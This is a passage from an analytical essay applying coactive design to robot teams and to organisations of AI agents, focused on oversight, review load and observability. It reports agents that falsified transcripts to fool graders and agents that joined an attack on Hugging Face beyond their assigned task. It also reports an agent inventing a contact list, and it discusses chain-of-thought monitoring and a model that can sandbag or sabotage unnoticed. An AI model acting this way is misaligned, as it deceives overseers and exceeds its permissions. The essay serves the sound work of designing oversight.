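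Those figures come from the people who invented the method and cover only five runs of one task. Other teams may have recovered from failures just as often without a table. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the redesign of the grasping script, in which the same team changed how much the operator could see and correct while keeping the robot and the task the same. However, Johnson and colleagues describe the earlier versions only as frustrating and give no failure rate to compare with the final version's eight failures in 50.

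In a convincing test, two groups of engineers would have the same robot, task and training, but only one group would use interdependence analysis. The competitions did not include such a comparison, and it would be expensive to arrange with humanoid robots.

### What other teams found

Accounts from other competitors support some of IHMC's design choices. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from many of the teams in the Finals. They belonged to a rival team, a joint entry by Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University.

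Research on different teams found that operators wanted to control their robots at many levels and to switch between them quickly. Sometimes an operator wanted to move a single joint, and sometimes to mark where the robot should step or select a whole task. This matches IHMC's experience with joint control. Because not all of these teams had used coactive design, the finding also suggests that good engineers can discover the need for flexible control without the method.

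The reports also show that all of the top six teams, including IHMC, had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that the operators were the source of both the robots' good performance and many of their failures. They suggest, half seriously, that the best interface might be "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button", and they consider the interaction between people and robots the most cost-effective area for further research.

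This advice conflicts with giving the operator many levels of control, because each extra control that can help the operator recover from trouble also adds a chance of making a mistake under pressure. IHMC handled this with practice and a co-pilot with a checklist, but a company may be unable to provide these for every employee who works with a machine.

The rival team's robot estimated the forces acting on its body and stopped moving when it was about to push itself over. Once, during the drill task, it froze while leaning dangerously, and the operator moved it back to a safe position. The team says this detector prevented several falls, both during practice and in the competition. The detection was automatic, but it was useful because it gave a person time to step in. The example fits coactive design well, although the team did not present it that way.

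Atkeson and colleagues also give reasons to be cautious about the rankings. Hardware affected the results too, since the winners of both the Trials and the Finals had put a lot of work into keeping their robots' motors cool, and wheeled robots did well on flat floors. The researchers also argue that, among the teams that tried every task in the Finals, only the two from Carnegie Mellon had robots that could have got through both days without people physically rescuing them. They were judging their own robot, but the point is fair, because a robot that scores well after a reset may be of little use in a real disaster.

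### Automation and the number of operators

In an independent study of the 2013 Trials, Holly Yanco and colleagues observed eight of the teams and compared how they controlled their robots with their results. They associated better performance with more automation, fewer operators and more sensor fusion, which means combining the data from several sensors into one display. The study seems at first to count against coactive design.

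The finding about sensor fusion supports IHMC's approach, because its operators worked mainly from a single three-dimensional model. The finding about automation is compatible with coactive design, which does not require less automation. In the blocks game, the students preferred an agent that could search by itself to one that needed an instruction for every move.

The finding about operators is harder to reconcile with IHMC's four-person crew in the Finals. More people can catch more mistakes, but they also have to coordinate with one another. With only eight teams, the study could not show whether smaller crews caused better scores. A good design may instead have made a robot more capable, which would both raise the team's score and reduce the number of operators it needed.

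After the competition, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) moved toward more automation. It concluded that humanoid robots were not ready for real disasters, partly because they lacked autonomy and could not recognize and react to problems. It then built routines for whole activities, such as finding balls on the floor and picking them up. Each routine showed the operator what the robot was doing and what it planned to do next. If the robot planned a bad footstep, the operator could pause it, move the step and let it continue.

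The institute says that these features increased the operator's trust and made the work faster and more reliable. It tested them in a laboratory with good lighting, flat floors and a perfect network connection, and did not report a comparison with the same routines without them. The work shows that engineers can increase a robot's autonomy while keeping the operator involved, but it is still unknown how much the operator's involvement contributed.

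### When people and AI do worse together

Research on people who work with AI programs raises a more basic doubt about whether combining the two helps at all. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

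When people outperformed the AI system, combining the two tended to produce better results than either alone, but when the AI system was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. This is probably because people who know more than the AI system can tell when its advice is worth taking, while people who know less sometimes overrule it when it is right. The combinations also tended to do worse in decision-making tasks and better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

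These results count against any assumption that a human-machine team is better simply because it is a team, but they are less damaging to coactive design. In the interdependence analysis table, a person who cannot improve on the machine's judgement would be red as a supporter, so the machine should make that judgement alone. This depends on accurate ratings. A designer who assumes that human review always adds reliability would colour such a person yellow and build a check that makes the results worse.

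The experiments also tested a narrow kind of teamwork. In nearly all of them, the program gave advice and a person made the final decision, with little chance for either to question the other or divide the work differently. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involve few programs like today's AI agents. Supporters of coactive design would expect a person and a program to do better together if designers had worked out what each needed to observe, predict and direct, but these experiments did not test that.

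Researchers testing coactive design will need to measure teamwork separately from success. Upasana Biswas and colleagues tried this in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), using Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals in a shared kitchen. They counted how often one player's action set up something that the other then used, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other drops it in the pot. Agents trained to cooperate scored well with human partners, but the two players seldom relied on each other's actions in this way, and teams with higher scores did not necessarily work together more.

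In a kitchen where each player can make soup alone, this may be sensible, and passing more onions would only slow them down. The measure becomes informative when the task gives the players a reason to help each other. An experimenter could then change what each player can see of the other's plans and check whether they help each other more and make meals faster.

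## Applying interdependence analysis to an organization of many AI agents

The blocks game had at most eight players, and IHMC's robot had a crew of four in its last competition. A company may give its paperwork to hundreds of AI agents, which rely on each other as well as on the people in charge. A designer can still draw up an interdependence analysis table for such a company, but filling it in becomes harder and more error-prone as the number of agents rises.

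### Three agents and a finance officer

A hypothetical company uses three AI agents to help pay its suppliers. The intake agent reads each invoice and records the supplier, the amount and the bank account. The checking agent compares this record with the purchase order and the company's file on the supplier. The payment agent sends the approved payments to the bank in one batch at four o'clock. A finance officer deals with whatever the agents cannot settle.

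The table below covers three of the capacities this job requires. It uses the colours of the original table but shows only one arrangement for each capacity.

| Required capacity | Performer | Supporter | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the amount on the invoice | Intake agent (yellow): misreads some poor scans | Checking agent (yellow): can compare the amount with the purchase order | Soft: the check catches some errors |
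| Establish that a new bank account belongs to the supplier | Checking agent (orange): can see that the account has changed, but not who asked for the change | Finance officer (orange): can telephone the supplier | Hard: nobody can settle the question without the call |
| Put the payments in order when cash is short | Payment agent (green): goes by the due dates | Finance officer (green): knows which suppliers give a discount for early payment | Soft: the advice saves money |

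The second row matters most, because a fraudster can pose as a supplier and ask the company to send its next payment to a new account. If the designer decides to support the officer's help with this, observability requires that the officer can see the old and new account numbers, the message requesting the change, and a telephone number that the company already had on file. Directability requires that the officer can hold that one payment without stopping the others. Predictability requires that the officer can be sure the batch will not leave before four o'clock, in order to plan the calls.

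So far the analysis resembles the one for Fong's robot, but that robot both asked the question and acted on the answer. Here the checking agent notices the change, the officer decides, and the payment agent has to leave the payment out of the batch.

The intake agent can also defeat this arrangement by copying the new account number into the supplier's file while reading the invoice. The checking agent will then compare the new number with itself and see no change. The officer will hear nothing and the money will go to the fraudster, even though the design meets all three requirements. The designer therefore also needs a requirement between the two agents. The checking agent must be able to see the account number as it was before the invoice arrived.

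*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, recommends fixed forms for such handoffs. An agent that passes on a paragraph of free text can leave something out without anyone noticing. If it has to fill in a form with separate fields for the old and new accounts, an empty field can stop the invoice. The report cites a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

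### What grows with the number of parties

In principle, any of the company's four parties could perform a given task, and each of the other three could help or not. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, possible arrangements for one task. For n parties, the number is n × 2^(n−1).

The number of possible observability, predictability and directability requirements grows more slowly. Each party might need to observe each of the others, and the officer's view of the payment agent is separate from the payment agent's view of the officer. With n parties, there are n(n−1) directed pairs for each of the three requirements.

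| Parties | Arrangements for one task | Cells to colour in one row of the full table | Directed pairs for each requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 100 | 90 |
| 100 | About 6 × 10^31 | 10,000 | 9,900 |

The table that Johnson and colleagues designed limits this growth. It has columns for performers and supporters, so for n parties each row has only n × n cells. With ten parties, an analyst has to colour 100 cells in each row, which is tedious but possible.

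The saving comes from rating each supporter separately, which assumes that its help is equally useful whoever else is helping. That is roughly true of lifting a box, where a second helper adds a second pair of arms, but less true of checking, where a second checker adds little if it finds only the errors the first one found.

The number of pairs also overstates the work, because most pairs need no support. The payment agent, for example, doesn't need to watch the intake agent read a scan. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents, other than coding tools that start several worker agents. When agents worked in stages, one usually handed its whole context to the next, and often only one was active at a time.

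A designer can reduce the number of pairs further by sending everything through a coordinating agent. Ten parties then have 18 directed links rather than 90. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents to networks of computers, where engineers have long known the drawbacks of this arrangement. A coordinator cuts down on messages and conflicting changes, but one slow member can hold up everyone else. In the terms of the interdependence analysis table, the coordinator is also a single point of failure.

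Designers can find it hard to know which pairs of agents they may safely ignore, because agents influence each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organizing an event when one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A chart of who sends messages to whom would not have shown that an empty file could mislead the whole team.

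### Roles in place of individuals

Johnson and colleagues let designers use roles as column headings, which keeps the table small. Suppose the company grows until it has 60 intake agents, 30 checking agents, nine payment agents and the same officer. Grouping these 100 parties into four roles brings the designer back to 32 arrangements and 12 directed pairs.

This works if the agents in one role behave alike. In some ways that assumption is safer for AI agents than for people, since 60 copies of one model with the same instructions have more in common than 60 clerks. But Reid and colleagues point out that each running copy has its own context and acts as a distinct entity. Language models can respond differently to small changes in wording, and they can lose track of a task during a long exchange. A yellow cell for "intake agent" is therefore an average across the copies, and doesn't show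 the officer when one of them is misreading invoices.

Where the copies behave alike, they also share their faults. If one intake agent misreads a supplier's new invoice layout, all 60 will probably misread it, whereas at least one of 60 clerks would probably read it correctly and mention the problem. The role column therefore overstates the reserve of labour, because the other copies fail at the same time as the agent they are supposed to replace.

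Grouping agents by role also hides the relationships between agents in the same role. If a supplier sends the same invoice by e-mail and by post, two intake agents may each record it and the company may pay twice, even though each agent handled its own copy correctly. To notice this risk, the designer has to list "another intake agent" as a separate party. Doing so for all three kinds of agent brings the table to seven parties, with 42 directed pairs and 448 arrangements for each task, which is still far fewer than a table of 100 individuals would require.

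The other assumption is that roles stay fixed. An intake agent has no permission to send money, but it may be able to ask the payment agent, which does. Language models tend to treat a request from another agent as legitimate, so the payment agent may comply. The intake agent has then, in effect, acquired a role that the table does not give it. Reid and colleagues call this failure a "confused deputy". The company can prevent it by making the payment agent verify, before each payment, that the approval came from the checking agent or the officer.

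Some agents can also start new agents and divide up the work as they see fit, so a table of roles may be out of date within an hour. IHMC's joint activity graph is better suited to such agents, because a separate program keeps track of who has taken which task. Roles are a reasonable shortcut for agents with narrow jobs and permissions that software enforces, as long as the designer adds the extra columns, but they are a poor guide to agents that decide for themselves how to organize a project.

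### How many agents one person can look after

Even an accurate table doesn't show how many agents the finance officer can handle, but roboticists have a formula for this. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich begin with neglect tolerance, the measure that the researchers in the blocks game used to rank their agents. They imagine a simple robot that travels in the direction its user chooses until it meets a tree or a rock. The longer the user ignores the robot, the more likely it is to have stopped. Its neglect tolerance is how long the user can ignore it before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable level.

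Interaction effort is what the person has to spend to get the robot working well again, usually expressed as time. Olsen and Goodrich combine the two to estimate fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (neglect tolerance + interaction effort) / interaction effort

Suppose a checking agent can work for 45 minutes before too many doubtful invoices are waiting for an answer, and the officer needs five minutes to deal with them. The agent takes five minutes in every 50, or a tenth of the officer's time, so the fan-out is 10. The company could raise it to 19 by doubling the neglect tolerance to 90 minutes or by halving the interaction time to two and a half minutes.

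Olsen and Goodrich warn that real teams fall short of the calculated figure. A task may have too little work for ten robots, or too little space for them to move. The person also has to remember what each robot was doing, so interaction effort rises as the number of robots grows. A high neglect tolerance is not always a good sign either, because an engineer can increase it just by slowing the robot down so that it takes longer to reach the next rock.

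Interaction effort is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, and an observer cannot tell whether a person looking at a screen is thinking about the robot or something else. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measure the fan-out and how long the robots stay active, and calculate the interaction effort from those.

The formula suits a person with several separate machines, each with its own job. Johnson and colleagues drew on a 1967 book by the organization theorist James Thompson, who called this pooled interdependence because each unit makes its own contribution to the whole. He distinguished it from sequential interdependence, in which one unit needs another's output, and reciprocal interdependence, in which each needs the other's. Supplier payments are sequential, but they become reciprocal when the checking agent sends an invoice back to the intake agent to be read again.

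If ten separate agents share the work and one stops, the company loses a tenth of its output until the officer gets to it. In a chain, one stoppage soon leaves every later agent with nothing to do. Suppose the intake, checking and payment agents each need attention about every 45 minutes, independently and at random. The chain then needs attention about every 15 minutes. If the officer also takes ten minutes rather than five, because it is unclear which agent caused the trouble, the formula gives (15 + 10) / 10, or 2.5 chains. The officer can therefore handle seven or eight agents in chains, compared with ten working separately.

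A designer can deal with stoppages by measuring the chain as if it were one machine. Errors that do not stop the work are harder to deal with. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot may approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end, so it seems effective when it is not. Similarly, a payment agent with a fraudster's account number will keep paying at full speed. Its neglect tolerance looks excellent, and testing the payment agent by itself would not reveal the problem, which began with the intake agent.

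Dependence between tasks also limits what a company gains from adding agents, however good the supervision. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming tasks. In some sets, 18 tasks were independent of each other, while in others 16 were interdependent. They compared the results with Amdahl's law from computing, which implies that if half of a job has to happen in sequence, adding processors can make it at most twice as fast. As the law predicts, larger teams saved the most time on the independent tasks and almost none on the interdependent ones. With two of the three models tested, teams also fell well short of the predicted limit on the independent tasks.

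### Human review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies have had the most experience with this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double developers' productivity within 12 months. Productivity meant the number of pull requests each developer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

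The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
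| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. If the earlier figures also date from early 2025, the number of requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers coped with the extra work partly by spending less effort on each request, though they may have read some of the requests they approved without comment carefully and found nothing to say. By Olsen and Goodrich's formula this would count as an improvement, since interaction effort fell and fan-out rose, but the formula is a fair measure of supervision only if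 the quality of the work stays the same.

The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider these results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that the measures miss undetected defects, serious incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI because it set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

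In coactive terms, human review was a soft dependency at this company, because the work continued when there was less review. This only weakly supports cutting the finance officer's checks. Developers can usually undo a bad code change, but a company may never recover a payment sent to a fraudster.

Data from other organizations show a similar decline, though AI is probably only part of the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for requests that showed signs of AI, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. For contributors who operated fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could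 detect any use of AI, and it later fell below 30%. By June 2026, comments had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on requests that used AI, and to 46% on the others.

AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code by people. If that holds generally, a company that produces more code with AI will have more changes to review and will need more review for each one.

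### A second agent as a checker

Software did most of the new reviewing at the company in He and colleagues' paper. The payments company could likewise add a second checking agent. How much this helps depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes.

Suppose two agents check the same 1,000 faulty invoices, and each misses 10%, or 100 of them. If the second agent's misses are unrelated to the first's, it will catch 90 of the 100 that the first missed, and ten will get past both. Now suppose their misses have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means both agents always miss the same invoices. The share that both miss is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, so 55 faulty invoices get past both. The second agent is still useful, but it catches 45 of the first agent's misses instead of 90.

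Evidence suggests that language models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On one test, two models that were both wrong would have picked the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, but they agreed considerably more often. One pair of related models agreed 97% of the time. Reid and colleagues, drawing on the same research, put the typical rate at about 60% across more than 350 models.

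Buying the second agent from a different developer seems to reduce the problem only a little. In the largest set of results, with 349 models, two models from the same company were about seven percentage points more likely to agree on a wrong answer than two from different companies. In a set of 71 models, the difference was about two points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

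*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. On its benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may reflect weaker models outvoting a stronger one. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that one of the models had given.

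These studies tested models on exam questions and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This differs from the correlation between two agents' misses, so the figure of 0.5 can't come from these studies. A company would have to measure that correlation on its own invoices, by planting known errors and counting how many of the first agent's misses the second one catches.

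Agents that see each other's work can make the problem worse. Reid and colleagues explain that developers train models to be agreeable to their users, and models tend to defer to the apparent consensus of other agents. They suggest hiding the agents' answers from each other until each has given its own. They also cite Barrak's study of a team in which one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticized the result. A bad plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

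The interdependence analysis table can represent all this, because a supporter's colour describes what its help would do for a particular performer. A second checking agent with an excellent test score should be red if it never catches anything that the first one misses, but a designer may well colour it yellow based on its score.

A supporter that uses different evidence is probably more valuable than one that rereads the same evidence. Both checking agents see the invoice and the supplier's file, so a convincing forgery may fool both. The finance officer may be slower and less accurate than either agent, but can phone the supplier.

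### Management built for people

Reid and colleagues think that several of the methods companies have long used to get reliable results from unreliable employees still work with AI agents. A company can give each agent only the permissions its job requires, keep records of what it does, and separate duties so that no single agent can both start a payment and approve it.

Separation of duties carries over only in part from people to AI agents. It works with people partly because a clerk who wants to steal has to find a colleague who will also risk being dismissed. An AI agent has no job to lose, and two agents that use the same model may accept the same misleading sentence in an invoice without colluding. The company should still separate their permissions, since an intake agent without access to the bank cannot send money. But it should not count the two agents' agreement as two independent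 judgements.

Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and legal liability do not deter agents, which may exist only for the length of a task. They recommend that a responsible party answer for each agent's actions and for the limits on what the agent can do. For the supplier payments, that party might be the finance officer, who would then need enough time to check what the agents send before approving it.

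Agents also work much faster than people, so an error can spread through several of them before anyone can step in. The four o'clock batch makes payments slower than they need to be, but it is useful because it gives the officer the afternoon to find mistakes.

Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how much work each reviewer handles, so that reviewers are not overwhelmed. A company would track how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers approve them and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the company would have to slow the work down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. The report is a framework based on published research and conversations with companies, and it does not test this measure. The proposal does address what happened at He and colleagues' company, where the load on each reviewer doubled.

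Johnson and colleagues count time as part of a party's capacity, so a limit on time belongs in the interdependence analysis table. Suppose the finance officer can make 30 telephone calls a day and the agents report 50 changed bank accounts. The officer's orange rating is correct for the first 30 accounts but should be red for the other 20, whose payments must wait until the next day or until the company finds someone else to make the calls.

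## Whether people can observe what an organization of AI agents is doing

The finance officer has to know that a supplier's bank account has changed before telephoning the supplier about it. For that to happen, the agents' activity has to leave a record, the record has to be true, somebody has to be able to interpret it, and it has to reach that person in time to act. If the intake agent writes the new account number over the old one, there is no record of the change. If the checking agent reports a check it did not make, the record is false. Even an accurate notice is of little use if the officer misses its significance among 400 others, or reads it an hour after the money left.

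Each condition can fail while the others hold, so a company whose reports arrive too late will not solve the problem by recording more.

An incident in July 2026 tested all four. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find clues about how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI gave two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, access to the agents' records.

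### What agent traces record

The usual record of an agent's work is a trace, which lists the steps of a run in order. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) recommends tracing calls to language models, use of tools and databases, input from people and messages between agents. For the supplier payments, a trace would show when the intake agent opened an invoice, what it sent to the model, what amount the model returned and what the agent passed on to the checking agent.

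Moshkovich and Zeltyn of IBM Research found two gaps in the tools available in 2025. Developers had no widely adopted conventions for labelling the steps an agent takes, which made it hard to combine traces from different suppliers' agents. The tools also captured little of how an agent planned or reconsidered its work.

Traces take up a lot of space, so Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest keeping a sample and recording more when something unusual happens. A random sample can show that the intake agent has become slower or misreads more scans than last month, but it is a poor way to catch a single fraud. If the company keeps one trace in ten, it has a 90% chance of discarding the trace of any particular payment, and a competent forgery may not look unusual enough to trigger the extra recording.

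Even a complete trace can leave out what a supervisor most needs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, note that a list of messages and tool calls does not show what work remains, who is responsible for it, or what evidence supports each claim of progress. They propose a record with three linked parts, illustrated here with the supplier payments.

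| Part | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation graph | What the agents did and produced, and which later steps used it | The checking agent read the invoice and sent the message "account in order" |
| Obligation graph | Each piece of work, with its status and the party responsible | "Confirm the new account" belongs to the finance officer and is still open |
| Audit map | Links from each change in the work to the action and the evidence behind it | The officer's note of a telephone call to the supplier |

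The obligation graph has separate statuses for finished work, work awaiting validation and validated work. If an agent sends the message "account in order" without evidence, the cooperation graph will include the message, but the system will not count the account as confirmed.

This might have helped the AI Village agents that spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented, because the claim that the list existed would have needed evidence. But the designer decides in advance what counts as evidence, and if the check had required only a file with the right name, the empty file would have passed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees of correct results depend on the quality of these checks.

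In the experiments, a program used the record to question unsupported steps and reassign work while the agents were still working. This raised the teams' final performance by 15.1 percentage points in controlled runs and by 31.0 with real language models, compared with a program that had the same record but did not intervene. The gain therefore came from the interventions.

Zhang and colleagues assume the agents are fully cooperative and have no strategies of their own. Their record also covers only the kinds of action the designer has listed. The July agents wrote to each other through a service OpenAI had provided for installing software, so a list of the service's intended uses would not have included messaging.

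Investigators later recovered most of what the agents had written. METR estimates that its data included a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, however, and some agents had also exchanged files elsewhere. The data came from searches that OpenAI designed after it learned about the board.

A record of actions may also fail to identify who took them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack but at first did not know which model was behind them. A company could have the same trouble with its own agents. If 60 intake agents share one login, the log will show only that "intake" changed a supplier's file, and the officer will not know which copy to stop.

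### Whether the record is true

When a nurse tells a surgeon that the patient's blood pressure is steady, the surgeon relies on both the nurse's skill and the nurse's intention to help. People rely on an agent's status report in the same way. The report is credible only if the agent keeps to the basic compact, the agreement to work together and to warn the others of trouble.

Suppose the checking agent checks 90% of new accounts and skips the rest. If it always reports honestly, every account marked "checked" was checked. If it writes "checked" every time, 90% of those reports are true, which the officer could have assumed without reading them. If it admits to half of the checks it skipped, about 95% of its "checked" reports are true. The report is useful to the extent that the agent would have written something different if it had not done the work.

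Developers can weaken that link without meaning to. If training rewards an agent for seeming to succeed, it may learn to report success whether or not it succeeded. The officer is safer with a record that the agent has no part in writing, such as the bank's own list of payments.

The July transcripts were meant to be such records, but some agents found ways to make them misleading. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, the agent had at some point made it appear that it took one action when it had taken another. These falsifications were small tests and easy to spot. METR found no large or well-hidden falsification but could not rule it out, since good falsification would be hard to find. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering. Those that gave a reason wanted to fool the program they believed would grade them, rather than people.

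OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered an existing log, and METR did not find a successful case of that either. But a transcript that shows an action the agent did not take will mislead its reader regardless of how the false entry was made.

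The agents kept to something like the compact with each other. They answered questions, warned newcomers about mistakes that could hurt their chances, and agreed on words for claiming a job or telling others to hold off. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An observer who saw only how well they cooperated might have thought the system was working as intended, but the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

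### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning as they work. This text, called the chain of thought, can reveal an intention that a status report leaves out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several AI companies and safety organizations, calls the chance to monitor it "new and fragile". *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), a paper from OpenAI, says that reading the reasoning has proven effective for detecting misbehavior, but that changes in training or larger models might make it less effective.

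The July agents show how informative an agent's reasoning can be. They were careful about how their actions would look to the grader, yet wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving it. OpenAI had not been monitoring the reasoning in this kind of research as closely as it monitored its own programmers' use of the models. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight, about a system it expanded because of the incident, but the estimate is plausible given how frank the agents were.

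On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Some months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented models' lack of such control as reassuring.

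OpenAI notes that most of the findings come from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade the monitors. It found no sign that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This result is encouraging if it means Astra behaves better, but it is harder to interpret if the flags came from monitors that read the models' reasoning, because a model that reveals less in its reasoning would also draw fewer flags.

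For now, written reasoning is better evidence that an agent is misbehaving than that it is behaving well. A supervisor has good reason to stop an agent that writes that it intends to fake a result, but the absence of suspicious reasoning is less reassuring with Astra than it was with Sol. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends monitoring reasoning as one layer of protection among several.

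The evidence may get weaker still. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which lets a model do more of its processing without writing it down. Several safety experts told the magazine they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. A company that supervises its agents by reading their reasoning could therefore lose much of its ability to supervise them the next time it changes models.

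### Whether anyone can interpret the record

METR's investigators could read the agents' messages but found many of them difficult to understand without a lot of context. The agents had coined their own abbreviations and used ordinary words in special senses. For example, an agent was "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task in a way that it thought would disqualify it. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was usually the name of an agent.

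People who supervise agents in everyday work struggle with it too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them daily. It describes four forms of oversight. Developers set limits and instructions before the agent starts, work out a plan with it, watch it as it runs and review the result. Earlier research had mostly covered the last two. The first two probably make the later ones easier, because a developer who has agreed to a plan knows what to look for in the result.

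The developers found it hard to review code they had not written, so they took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other studies in which agents' code passed its tests and still did not work. They conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

It is often sensible for a developer to check test results instead of reading every line of an agent's code. Coactive design calls for enough observability to support the work, and reading every line might cancel out the time saved by using an agent. The danger is that developers gradually come to look only at the tests. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, a developer who reads neither is relying entirely on the agent's account of its own work.

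The study covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. It can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced, heavy users at well-resourced companies and expect other people to find oversight harder. That group includes the finance officer, who may never have written a program.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are more pessimistic, arguing in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. The argument goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators get less practice as machines do more of the work, an irony of automation much like Endsley's conundrum.

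Mitchell and colleagues describe a person trying to get a job done while also judging whether each step an agent takes is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval. After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they become worse at recognizing when it has gone wrong. If developers then train future models on people's feedback, a tired supervisor's careless approvals could teach those models that poor work is acceptable.

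They propose remedies for the companies that build agents and the companies that use them. The examples in the table are for the supplier payments.

| Who acts | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
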